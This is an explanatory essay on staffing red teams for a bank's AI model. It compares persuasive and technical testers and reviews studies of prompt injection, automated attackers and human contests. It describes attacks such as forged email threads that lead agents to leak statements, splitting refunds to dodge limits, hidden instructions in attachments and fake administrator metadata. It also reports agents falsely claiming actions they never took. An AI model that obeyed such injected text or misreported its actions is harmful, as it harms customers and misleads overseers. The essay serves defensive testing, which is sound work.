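The persuader works in the chat window. She asks for a refund of a late fee that the policy doesn't cover, and the assistant refuses. Over the next few conversations she tries different characters and moods. She gets £45 by playing a patient customer who asks about the rule, agrees that it is sensible and only then mentions losing her job. She also gets the assistant to write a fake security alert in the bank's name by saying it is for staff training. When she claims that a branch manager has already approved a refund, the assistant accepts this without checking.

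The technical tester starts by listing everything the assistant reads and every tool it can use. He finds that the payment software checks the size of each refund but not the daily total, so the assistant can pay a £950 claim as five refunds of £190. The account-lookup tool opens any customer's account, no matter who is writing. He also gets the assistant to follow instructions hidden in a PDF. He asks for the fake security alert once, gets a refusal and records a pass.

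| Fault | Persuader | Technical tester |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a forbidden refund after a long, friendly conversation | Found | Missed |
| Writes a fake security alert in the bank's name | Found | Missed |
| Accepts an unchecked claim that staff approved a request | Found, with a story about a manager | Found, by imitating an internal note |
| Pays several refunds that add up to more than £200 | Missed | Found |
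| Obeys hidden text in an attachment | Missed | Found |
| Can open any customer's account | Missed | Found |
| Emails a customer's statement to an outsider | Missed | Missed |

Both testers found the third fault, but in different ways. Participants in the agent contest run by Gray Swan AI also mixed stories with formatting. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, some imitated system instructions, some wrote fake reasoning in which the model seemed to have already approved the request, and some claimed that a new session had begun. One template could be reused with very little persuasive or technical skill, by changing only the harmful task. It worked for 58% of the target behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

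### A fault that needs both skills

Neither tester got the assistant to send a customer's statement to an outsider. The technical tester knew that the lookup tool would open any account and that the assistant could email any address. He hid a blunt order in an email, and the assistant ignored it. The persuader could have written something more believable, but she didn't know about the lookup tool and never tried.

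Working together, they forge an email thread in which a customer seems to ask the bank to send her statement to a new accountant, and an employee seems to agree. The assistant treats the matter as settled. Whether the statement leaves the bank depends on both the email and the tool:

| | Tool opens only the sender's account | Tool opens any account |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt hidden order | The assistant ignores it | The assistant ignores it |
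| Convincing email thread | The assistant tries, but the software refuses | The statement goes to the attacker |

Restricting the tool would prevent the leak no matter which email arrived, and is probably easier than training the model to spot every forged thread. The technical tester had already found the loose permission, but he might have called it a minor fault because his own email failed to exploit it.

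In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar attack. They simulated more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal, and built an automated attacker that looks for ways to misuse the agents working in them. In one example, a forged email thread makes it look as if the user has approved a request, and the agent retrieves confidential data and sends it to the attacker.

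In another example, the attacker plants three ordinary-looking requests in different places: to update an emergency contact, to pay a deposit to that contact, and to work through a to-do list. The agent makes the attacker the emergency contact and then sends the money. Planning this attack requires knowing which sources the agent will read and what a routine request looks like. A program supplied both kinds of knowledge, so the example doesn't show that the attack needs two people.

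OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering. If that is right, testers skilled in persuasion could be useful for writing malicious emails as well as chat messages. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with online scams misleading. One reason for caution is that an employee who reads a forged email knows it is an email, while the assistant receives it in the same text as its own instructions. Hidden text that no employee would see can therefore manipulate a model.

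### Conversation with and without injected instructions

Combining the two approaches can also backfire. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), the study that found different success rates in Chinese and English, had GPT-5.4 play a con artist who could reach an agent only by sending it messages. In 160 Chinese tasks, the con artist tried to get money or private information through conversation alone. It then repeated the tasks with instructions injected into its messages, such as an order to ignore the safety rules.

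| Model under attack | Conversation alone | With injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 58.1% | 70.6% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% |

A tester who used only conversational persuasion would rate GPT-6 about twice as safe as Claude Opus 4.6. But attacks with injected instructions succeeded nearly three times as often on GPT-6 as on Opus. These blunt instructions may have helped Opus detect scams that it would otherwise have missed.

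Using only one kind of tester can give misleading results. If the bank had added a safety prompt to GPT-5.4 and hired only the persuader, it might have seen one success in 160 tasks. It would not have known that the number rises to 72 when the attacker adds instructions.

Across the 11 models that He et al. tested without extra safety prompts or training, the success rates for social engineering and technical attacks have a rank correlation of about 0.83, so a model that did well in one condition usually did well in the other. Their suggestion that resisting the two kinds of attack takes independent abilities therefore seems too strong, although some correlation is inevitable because the second condition also included the conversation. The exceptions still matter to a bank choosing one model.

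The injected instructions also changed what the attacker gained. On MiniMax-2.7, the success rate rose by 12.5 points, but the user's average loss per task fell from ¥1,413 to ¥529. Leaking a password counted as a success even if no money moved, so the instructions may have produced more leaks and fewer large payments. A bank that compares testers only by success rate would miss the fall in losses.

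### Replies and actions

The persuader needs to see what the assistant does as well as what it writes. He and colleagues counted how often agents claimed to have taken an action, such as calling the police or transferring money, without using the tool for it. In the 160 tasks without injected instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims and GPT-6 made 54. If the bank's assistant tells the persuader that it has refunded £180, she could easily report a success when no money has moved.

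The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's Agents SDK or Google's ADK often carried out a harmful action and only then refused to do it. A tester who sees only the chat window would record a pass. The technical tester would probably check the payment log out of habit, and the persuader should have access to it too.

It can also be hard to decide whether successful persuasion counts as a successful attack. One scenario in the Gray Swan contest required participants to make a sales agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. One participant convinced the agent that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual, so ten times the price seemed fair. The automated judge accepted this, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists it as a false success because the agent did not know it was overcharging. The bank would probably care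 less about what its assistant believed, since it loses money on a forbidden refund even if the customer got it by inventing a fact.

### How far the techniques overlap

A tester who knows only one kind of attack may miss most of the faults that other attacks would expose. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinVault*, tested agents in 31 simulated financial jobs, such as approving loans and processing insurance claims. The simulations contained 107 known weaknesses and working databases, so the researchers could check what an agent had actually done. They tried eight techniques on each weakness. The success rates of five of these on three models were:

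| Technique | GPT-5 Mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 32.7% | 29.0% | 42.1% |
| Impersonating an authority | 29.9% | 25.2% | 27.1% |
| Emotional manipulation | 26.2% | 25.2% | 38.3% |
| Injecting structured data (JSON) | 28.0% | 20.6% | 26.2% |
| Encoding the request | 15.9% | 12.1% | 43.0% |

Encoding was the least successful of the eight techniques on GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, but tied for the most successful on Qwen3-235B. So a technical tester who relied on encoding could look very good or very bad depending on which model the bank had chosen.

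Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 7.4% of the time on average, but at least one of the eight techniques worked on 22 of the 107 weaknesses (20.6%). That share would have been about 7% if all the techniques had worked on the same weaknesses, and about 59% if they had all worked on different ones. The techniques therefore overlapped a good deal, but a tester who used only one would have found about eight of the 22 weaknesses on average.

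Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly lower average success rate, 6.7%, but 28 of its weaknesses were exploited by at least one technique. Haiku therefore looks safer than Sonnet by the number of successful attacks, but less safe by the number of distinct faults.

Yang and colleagues argue that persuasive attacks are especially effective where the agent has a lot of discretion, as in insurance. Attacks on Qwen3-Max succeeded more often in insurance (65.2%) than in payments (41.1%), but attacks on Gemini Flash succeeded less often in insurance (11.6%) than in payments (31.2%). The bank should therefore not assume that its payment tools need only a technical tester.

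These attacks were written in advance. Experts drafted them, a model produced variations, and experts checked the results. A persuader who could read the replies and adapt might have found more faults.

### The 2025 contest and the attacker's position

In the Gray Swan contest, direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. Persuaders mostly make direct attacks and technical testers mostly make indirect ones, but the gap in success rates doesn't necessarily mean that technical skill is much more useful than persuasion.

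However, both figures come from the same pool of participants, whom the organisers put in very different positions. In a direct attack, the participant was the user and had to get the agent to break its rules. One agent, a medical clerk, had explicit instructions never to look up any patient except the current user.

In the indirect scenarios that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* prints, an innocent user had already asked for help and the agent had fetched the material that the participant could alter. In one, the user wanted to find a local event involving exercise. Participants wrote the description of one of the events the agent had fetched, and tried to make the agent delete the user's calendar. They did not have to get the event published or make the agent read it.

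The agents' rules also differed. The calendar agent's job was to delete events "as explicitly requested", but its list of rules did not mention unauthorised deletions. In another indirect scenario, a hiring assistant had clear instructions to give the lowest score to any CV containing a request for a high one. The goals were therefore not equally hard, so the 21-point gap reflects the attacker's position and the goals as well as the participants' skill.

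Suppose the bank has both its testers attack from both positions:

| | Through the chat window | Through the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader | 6% | 24% |
| Technical tester | 5% | 30% |

In this invented example, moving from the chat window to the inbox adds 18 points for the persuader and 25 for the technical tester. The two testers differ by only one point in the chat window and six in the inbox. If the bank had tested only the persuader in the chat window and the technical tester through the inbox, it would have seen 6% and 30% and might have attributed the whole gap to technical skill. The contest's figures combine all the participants, so readers cannot use them to separate the effect of the tester's skill from that of the route.

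The contest is still a good reason to test both routes, but it does not show which tester is better.

Gray Swan later ran a contest devoted to indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 3.2% is not directly comparable with the earlier 27.1%, because it counts successful attempts and the earlier figure counted successful sessions.

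Attackers in the later contest also had a harder goal. They had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and then write a final reply that gave the user no sign of it. They therefore had to think about both the agent's tools and what an ordinary reply would look like to the user.

Direct attacks sometimes succeed more often than indirect ones. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Code, OpenClaw (another agent framework) and OpenAI's agents were more vulnerable to direct attacks. In their tests, however, a direct attacker was a malicious user who could sometimes also plant material for the agent to read, so the result again depended partly on the attacker's position.

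### Models that attack other models

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues gave their attackers the same position and almost the same number of tries, but all the attackers were models. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The 22 attackers were open models the researchers had retrained not to refuse to take part. The targets also included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

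Each attacker tried to get the target to answer 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The researchers used up to four methods for each pair:

| Method | How it works | Tries per request |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Runs five separate searches and revises each prompt after reading the reply | 25 |
| TAP | Writes several prompts at once, keeps the best two and develops those further | 25 |
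| PAP | Writes one prompt for each of 25 randomly chosen persuasion strategies | 25 |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request gradually over a conversation | 24 |

The researchers counted a request as broken if any try worked, and they used the best method for each attacker-target pair. More capable attackers had higher average success rates, with a rank correlation above 0.84 between those rates and the attackers' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from engineering to law. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

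PAIR and TAP, the two iterative searches, beat PAP and Crescendo overall. This is weak evidence against persuasion, because PAP did not use the target's replies and so could not improve a prompt that failed. PAIR could also use role play and emotional appeals. A human persuader who adapts to the target's replies works more like PAIR than like PAP.

The lack of feedback cannot be the whole explanation, since Crescendo also adapts to replies. Panfilov and colleagues think Crescendo earned its earlier reputation by using GPT-4, a more capable attacker. PAP and Crescendo also did better than the searches on some of the best-protected targets, so a bank with a well-defended assistant might find them more useful than it would expect from the overall ranking.

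Another experiment tested how much it helps to judge which prompt is best. With PAIR and a fixed attacker, a better judge made the top-ranked prompt more likely to succeed, but made almost no difference when the researchers counted all 25 tries. Poor judgement therefore matters little to the persuader in the chat window, where she can keep trying. It matters more if she can send the bank only one email, because she has to choose her best draft.

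### Why the social science scores do not settle the question

The attackers' success correlated most strongly with their social science scores, but that does not mean the bank should hire psychologists.

More capable models score higher in nearly every subject, so general ability could raise both a model's psychology score and its success as an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between the two. People also specialise more than models do, so a pattern across 22 models may not hold across job applicants. A very persuasive applicant may know no chemistry.

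The attackers in the experiment also had little chance to use technical skill, because they could only send text to a chat model. They had no lookup tool to explore, no refund limit to get around and no attachment in which to hide instructions. Their instructions already included the search methods. A high score in physics or engineering also doesn't show that an attacker knows how to attack software.

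The science scores may have been less reliable too. The models answered the exam without writing out their working, which is a handicap in subjects that require calculation. After Qwen2.5-32B was retrained on harmful conversations to stop it from refusing, its chemistry score rose by 18 percentage points, while its psychology score fell by three. The conversations are unlikely to have taught it that much chemistry, so the gain probably reflected something else, such as how the model formatted its answers. Such noise would weaken the correlation between science scores and attack success.

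To learn which human testers it needs, the bank would have to test people.

### A forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues went on to predict how well a human attacker would do against future models. Their curve is

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The gap is the logit of the attacker's exam score minus the logit of the target's. The researchers assumed that the human would score 0.898, or 89.8%.

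If the target also scores 0.898, the gap is zero and the logit of success is −0.79, or a success rate of about 31%. If the target scores 0.95, its logit is 2.94 and the human's is 2.18, so the gap is −0.77. The curve then gives a logit of success of −2.12, or a success rate of about 11%.

| Target's exam score | Gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
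| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% |

These percentages are the share of harmful requests that the attacker would get the model to fulfill within about 25 tries, not the chance that a single message works.

The researchers tested no humans and instead put an assumed exam score into a curve fitted to attacks by models. Few people could score 0.898 across law, chemistry, history and psychology. According to the curve, a tester who scored 0.60 would succeed on only 0.6% of requests against a target that scored 0.95. It is hard to believe that a weak chemistry score would make a persuasive tester so much worse at getting refunds.

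The 31% figure also depends heavily on how the targets are combined. When the researchers fitted a separate line to each target, the predicted success rate for an equally capable attacker ranged from about 2% to 95%. The forecast leaves out four early Llama models that were much harder to break than their exam scores suggested. For the other 23 targets with published fits, the median slope is about 1.45 and the median intercept about 1.23. Taking the two medians separately is crude, but together they predict 77% success against an equal target and 53% against one at 0.95.

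Attacks written by people also give less support to the idea that capable models are safer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports little consistent relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resisted the contest's attacks. Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks, since contestants attacked tool-using agents and could do so indirectly.

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their four methods omit some things a human tester might do. Their attacks started afresh on each request, whereas a person can reuse a trick discovered on an earlier one. They also note that people discovered some effective strategies, such as attacks spread over several messages, that automated methods had not found on their own.

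The forecast covers only whether a model will answer a harmful request. Even if a more capable model resisted every story the persuader told it, the payment software would still not total the day's refunds.

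## When automated attackers assist or replace people

The bank could use a program to do some of its two testers' work, attacking the assistant thousands of times overnight. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a program that had found far more successful attacks than human testers. A year earlier, people had done better than a program in a different contest. Much of the difference between these results comes from what the people and programs were allowed to do and how the researchers counted successes.

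### How an automated attacker works

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most automated attacks as a loop. The program proposes attacks, scores the target's responses, selects the most promising attempts and updates its approach before trying again. A person who rewords a message after a refusal does much the same thing.

In their search program, a language model read several earlier attempts with their results and wrote new ones. The program placed each new attempt in material the target would read, and another model rated the outcome from 1 to 10. Unlike a pass or fail, this rating showed which failed attempts came close. The program also kept good attempts of different kinds to avoid spending all its attempts on one idea. It could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, but the results usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

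Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself, making the kinds of attack that earned a reward more likely. OpenAI used it to train GPT-Red, which it announced in July. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that the attacker trained alongside the models it was attacking. It earned a reward when a permitted attack worked, while the defending models earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. With only one defender, early versions often settled on a narrow kind of attack, so OpenAI used many defenders. The training took about as much computing power as the same stage of training for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

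A person using such a program on the bank's assistant would first choose a goal, such as getting a customer's statement sent to an outsider, and a place for the attack, such as the body of an email. The program would write an attack and try it on a test copy of the assistant. It would then use a record of what the assistant did and comments from judging models to revise the attack and try again. Finally, it would submit the one version that would count.

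GPT-Red can also write code to run its tests in bulk. In one example, it tried several versions of a message five times each, then submitted one that had worked every time. A human tester could do the same, but would probably find the repetition tedious.

Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of tries, an attacking model without this special training succeeded more often when it could learn from each response and revise its attack than when every try was independent. The difference was larger when the model had many tries.

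### GPT-Red against contest participants

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%. The scenarios came from Gray Swan's contest for indirect attacks, and OpenAI ran GPT-Red on its own replica of that contest. OpenAI had not used these scenarios or goals to train GPT-Red.

The conditions differed in several ways. Those for the people come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

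| | Contest participants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and place for the attack | Set in advance | Set in advance |
| Target | Several models under false names, which participants could switch between | GPT-5.1 |
| Tries | No fixed number, and effort varied between scenarios | Repeated tests before one final attack |
| Feedback | The agent's response, then a judgement on request | Test results that could include the agent's full record, judges' comments and token probabilities |
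| Preparation | Varying experience of red teaming | Large-scale training against OpenAI's models |

GPT-Red and the contest participants therefore had the same kind of task, but not the same budget or feedback. Wallace and colleagues do not report matching the number of tries, the time or the cost. The contest also required participants to hide the attack from the user, but it is unclear whether GPT-Red had to follow exactly the same rule.

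The 13% is also hard to interpret because OpenAI presents it as the share of scenarios in which people succeeded, while Wallace and colleagues say the comparison is between average attack success rates. These two measures can be very different when many people try the same scenario. If 130 people each had an independent 2% chance of breaking a scenario, the average success rate would be 2%, but there would be a 93% chance that at least one person succeeded.

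Another result suggests that the 13% reflects typical human attacks. GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as the people when it wrote one attack per scenario and could not test it first. One untested attack would be unlikely to match the best efforts of a large crowd. GPT-Red may therefore have beaten the average participant's attack by a wide margin without beating the participants' combined attacks.

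GPT-5.5 did much better once it could test its attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did better still, so practice and special training both seem to have helped. The contest participants could also practise before submitting, which makes it harder to explain their low figure by access alone.

Wallace and colleagues warn in a footnote that the result does not make GPT-Red better than people in every respect, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. The experiment could not test whether GPT-Red finds scenarios as well as people do, because somebody had already chosen them. GPT-Red also had less training on images, multi-message attacks, and jailbreaks. The bank should not assume that it could replace the persuader, who won her refund through a long, friendly conversation.

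GPT-Red has also worked outside a simulation. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, which talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals. GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. The attack used false metadata to pose as a trusted administrator, combining a pretext with technical formatting as the bank's two testers did in their forged email thread. No people attempted the same goals for comparison.

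OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in the replica contest, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. The participants' old attacks all failed, though one was mistakenly graded as a success.

Both tests favoured GPT-5.6. Its training had included attacks from the same program, and the people had written their attacks for older models and could not revise them. A bank whose supplier trains a model this way should also test it with a different program, or with people who can adapt their attacks to its responses.

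### The human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues (October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, often after testing against a fixed list of attacks. Automated attacks that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

The researchers also held an online contest with over 500 participants, covering ten models and five defences. The contest used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which agents handle tasks such as email, travel bookings and payments. Participants wrote text that an agent would read while it worked for a user. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

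The seven highest scorers shared $14,600, in prizes from $250 to $8,000. The shortest successful attack on each challenge also earned $200, which another participant could take by finding a shorter one. An attack succeeded if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. Each successful attack scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used. Software checked the results but made mistakes, so human judges decided appeals.

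For their main results, Nasr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the attacker's task, even if the attack didn't meet the contest's stricter rule. The automated attacks only had to get the agent to complete the task, so holding people to the contest rule would have been unfair.

The prizes rewarded people for continuing after they had broken a challenge, so a low success rate per submission doesn't necessarily mean that someone is a bad tester. They may have broken the challenge and then failed ten times to shorten the attack.

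Other figures from the contest show how misleading that rate can be. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 28.8% of submissions without a defence and in 43.7% with Spotlighting, a defence that marks which text the model should trust. Spotlighting might have made the model more vulnerable, but participants may also have learned from one version before attacking the other, or more skilled people may have chosen the defended version.

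Nasr and colleagues therefore compared people with the search program by counting how many scenarios each broke. The two had 29 scenarios in common:

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program | 69% |
| The two other participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

As a group, the people found attacks that the program missed. But up to about 500 people could try each scenario, while the program had one run of up to 800 tries, and the best individual beat it by only about two scenarios. People had also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

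The program would probably have done better with more runs, because its results varied a lot between runs. A second independent run could have raised its expected share from 69% to at most about 90%, or less if some scenarios were harder than others.

The group needed fewer tries than the program to break the same share of scenarios, but people write attacks more slowly, so they were not necessarily cheaper. The program also had more feedback than contest participants when it attacked the filters that detect prompt injections, because it received the filter's confidence score for whether an attack was present.

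The two comparisons between people and programs therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. GPT-Red had far more training for this task than the 2025 search program. Its headline result also probably compares it with typical human attacks, whereas the 100% in the earlier study counts anything that any person found.

### Seven specialists and two programs

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, September 2026) used a small professional team instead of a crowd to test a defence that turns emails, documents and other untrusted text into pictures before they reach the model. Models can read the pictures but are less likely to follow instructions in them, perhaps because they are trained to follow instructions mainly as text.

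The researchers paid seven experienced testers, recruited through a specialist company, to attack four models in AgentDojo's banking tasks. The testers could see each agent's response and the tools it had used. They worked for 144 hours, at a cost of about US$20,000, and submitted 2,894 strategies. Of these strategies, 386 worked on at least one model, as text or as a picture.

That is about one strategy every three minutes, and 13% of the strategies succeeded. The cost was about $139 an hour, $7 per strategy and $52 per success. The 386 successes overstate the number of separate faults, because many exploited the same weaknesses and each model had only 42 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal to break.

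Two programs also attacked the defence. One used reinforcement learning to write short endings for existing attacks, while the other used a language model to write and revise whole attacks. Zhang and colleagues then combined everything the people and programs had found and replayed it on each model. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of broken combinations out of 42:

| Model | People's attacks, as text | All attacks, as text | People's attacks, as pictures | All attacks, as pictures |
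|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 41 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 35 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues say the combined results cover 45 combinations, but the percentages for these four models correspond to whole numbers only if the total is 42.

On GPT-5.4 mini, when the attacks arrived as text, the programs broke 15 combinations that the people had missed. On GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the programs added nothing to what the people had found. However, the researchers only replayed attacks that the programs had developed against other models, while the specialists could attack both models directly. A program with the same access might have done better.

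Zhang and colleagues do not report the programs' results separately for these 42 combinations, so we can't tell exactly how much the people contributed. On GPT-5.4 mini, the number that only people broke could be anywhere from 0 to 20 of the 35. On Claude Opus 4.7, the people's attacks account for all six successes, but the programs may have found some of them too.

There is better evidence that the specialists improved on a fixed list of attacks. Seven templates developed with a coding agent's help broke none of 130 combinations on Claude Opus 4.7 and only one on GPT-5.5. The specialists broke six and eight, respectively, out of 42. The rates are not directly comparable because the templates covered a wider range of tasks. Still, a bank that used only the templates might have thought both models were almost immune.

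The specialists succeeded much less often on these two models than on the smaller ones, which is consistent with the forecast that people will find more capable models harder to attack.

The study does not show whether people or programs offer better value, because Zhang and colleagues report what the specialists cost but not the total for the programs. Running the programs also cost money, so the researchers limited one of them to 25 tasks during its search.

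### Dividing the work

Programs are well suited to repeated tries and small changes in wording. They can also replay old attacks whenever the bank changes its model or system prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did across six models. But a program should also search for new attacks on the new version, because the old ones may not work on it. When Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had written for one model and tried them on eight others, many failed.

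Automated attackers can invent attacks too. An early version of GPT-Red independently found the attack that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell also studied, in which injected text imitates a model's own reasoning. According to OpenAI, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI has noted that older automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

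**Choosing goals.** People chose the attackers' goals in all three studies, though a program might have been able to do it. OpenAI's earlier work used GPT-4T to brainstorm goals such as getting advice on how to steal a car. A current model with access to the bank's refund policy and list of tools might well suggest splitting a £950 claim into five refunds. The bank could use such suggestions, but it would still need someone to decide which losses matter most and which tests are safe to run.

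People who are looking for one fault sometimes find another. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives the example of testers who found that GPT-4o's speech sometimes imitated the user's voice. An automated attacker rewarded only for obtaining forbidden answers would not be trained to report this.

Turning text into pictures also caused copying errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied words containing digits, and other details such as email addresses, perfectly from text but with 92.7% accuracy from pictures. Across the models, many of the errors involved long numbers. A bank that measured only attack success might adopt the defence and then send customers' legitimate payments to the wrong accounts. Zhang and colleagues thought to check for copying errors, and software could then count them. This supports keeping people involved, but it does not show that they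 notice more than a program told to report anything unusual would.

**Judging validity.** Software can reliably check simple facts, such as whether £180 reached a particular account. It is less reliable when the rule is ambiguous, and an automated attacker may learn to exploit its mistakes. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system prompt banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Nasr and colleagues' attacker learned to raise its score against one defence by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed little about the defence. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

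People also need to examine failed attacks. In some of Zhang and colleagues' trials, no attack succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the records, the model had often postponed a payment because the request left out details, so it had not necessarily recognised the attack. The researchers then told the model in the system prompt that it had enough information to act. In the main experiment, which used that prompt, the specialists broke 41 of the 42 combinations.

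But people do not have to read every record. During training, Wallace and colleagues used software and language models to reject attacks that broke the rules, and judged from examples that this worked very well. The bank could check by hand all the reported successes and a sample of the failures, particularly if a result looked unusually good.

Someone who knows the product has to judge whether the original Haiku result was misleading, because that depends on how the bank uses its assistant. If the real assistant asks customers for missing details before it pays, the first system prompt was closer to reality.

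The same is true of what counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues' main rule required the agent to carry out the attacker's exact request, so a payment to the wrong account counted as a failed attack. The attacker gains nothing from such a payment, but the bank still loses the money. When the researchers also counted harmful attempts with wrong or missing details, the success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with text turned into pictures, rose from 41.5% to 47.7%.

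Microsoft divides these decisions among several teams. Its AI red team defines some categories of harm with the company's Office of Responsible AI, and product teams develop the fixes, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The paper does not test whether another arrangement would be better. But the refund staff at the bank would probably recognise the danger of five £190 payments more quickly than an outside specialist, and they could write a rule for a program to test every night.

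## Staffing and training a team for one application

The bank must now decide which people to hire, what each will do and for how long. Research on people who attack models describes their habits but gives employers little direct help. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) draws on interviews from December 2022 and January 2023 with 28 people who attacked models, mostly out of curiosity or for fun. Neither study measured who found more faults, but both show what tends to go wrong when nobody plans the work.

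### Choosing the attack goals

The bank can take its goals from a public dataset, let testers look for whatever they like, or write its own list.

A public dataset is quick to use and makes results easier to compare with other people's. But it won't contain the bank's refund rules, and the bank would be adopting someone else's idea of harm. One of the 22 interviewees chose mostly prompts about illegal activities because he considered these the most important and straightforward. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with the labels.

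Testers who explore freely can find faults that nobody thought to list, but they may crowd into a few familiar areas. Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared the topics of its testers' conversations with those from two earlier exercises that had given more open-ended instructions. The earlier conversations often clustered around malicious requests or personal data, although the organisers had not mainly targeted these. STAR's more detailed instructions produced no more clustering overall and kept testers closer to the intended subjects. The exercises used different people and models, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

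A bank testing one product should write its own list, starting with what the assistant can do and what the bank has promised about it. A model's published description helped a prizewinner at a DEF CON contest find a flaw, according to the winner's account for the Georgetown University research centre CSET. The organisers asked contestants to show that the model misbehaved more often than the description claimed. The winner started with an ordinary jailbreak, then noticed that the description didn't mention legal advice, and found that the model summarised laws that did not exist. The winner needed 20 different prompts to qualify for a larger prize, because the judges wanted evidence of a general flaw. The organisers later added a warning about professional advice to the description.

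The bank could spend about four fifths of its testing time on listed goals and the rest on exploration. If exploration finds more serious faults than the planned testing does, or customers complain about something that no goal covers, the bank needs a better list.

### Assigning abilities to the goals

For every goal, the team needs someone who can carry out the attack and someone who can recognise when it has worked. All-rounders are easier to schedule. Specialists can test more deeply but may miss faults that take two skills to find, such as the leak of a customer's statement. The bank can reduce that risk by having its specialists work together for part of the test, and should do this sooner if they keep reporting attacks that almost worked.

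Technical teams can easily leave out domain knowledge. None of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, though one said that machines could not reliably judge instructions for making poison gas and that professionals would have to check them. Nineteen had tested only single messages, which would not have revealed the refund that the bank's persuader won through a long conversation. The sample came mostly from universities, so company teams may work differently.

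In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's AI red team argues that red teaming needs people, partly for their subject expertise and knowledge of other cultures. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. A bank that serves customers in several languages needs a fluent speaker of each to attack the assistant and judge its replies.

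A well-designed test can sometimes make up for missing knowledge. The DEF CON prizewinner first tried to get the model to agree with common legal misconceptions, but had to read every answer closely to see whether it was wrong. The prizewinner then asked about invented laws, so any summary the model gave had to be false. The bank's testers could likewise ask about a fee that the bank doesn't charge, but this would not reveal mistakes about real fees. The prizewinner still concluded that testing legal advice requires a panel of lawyers.

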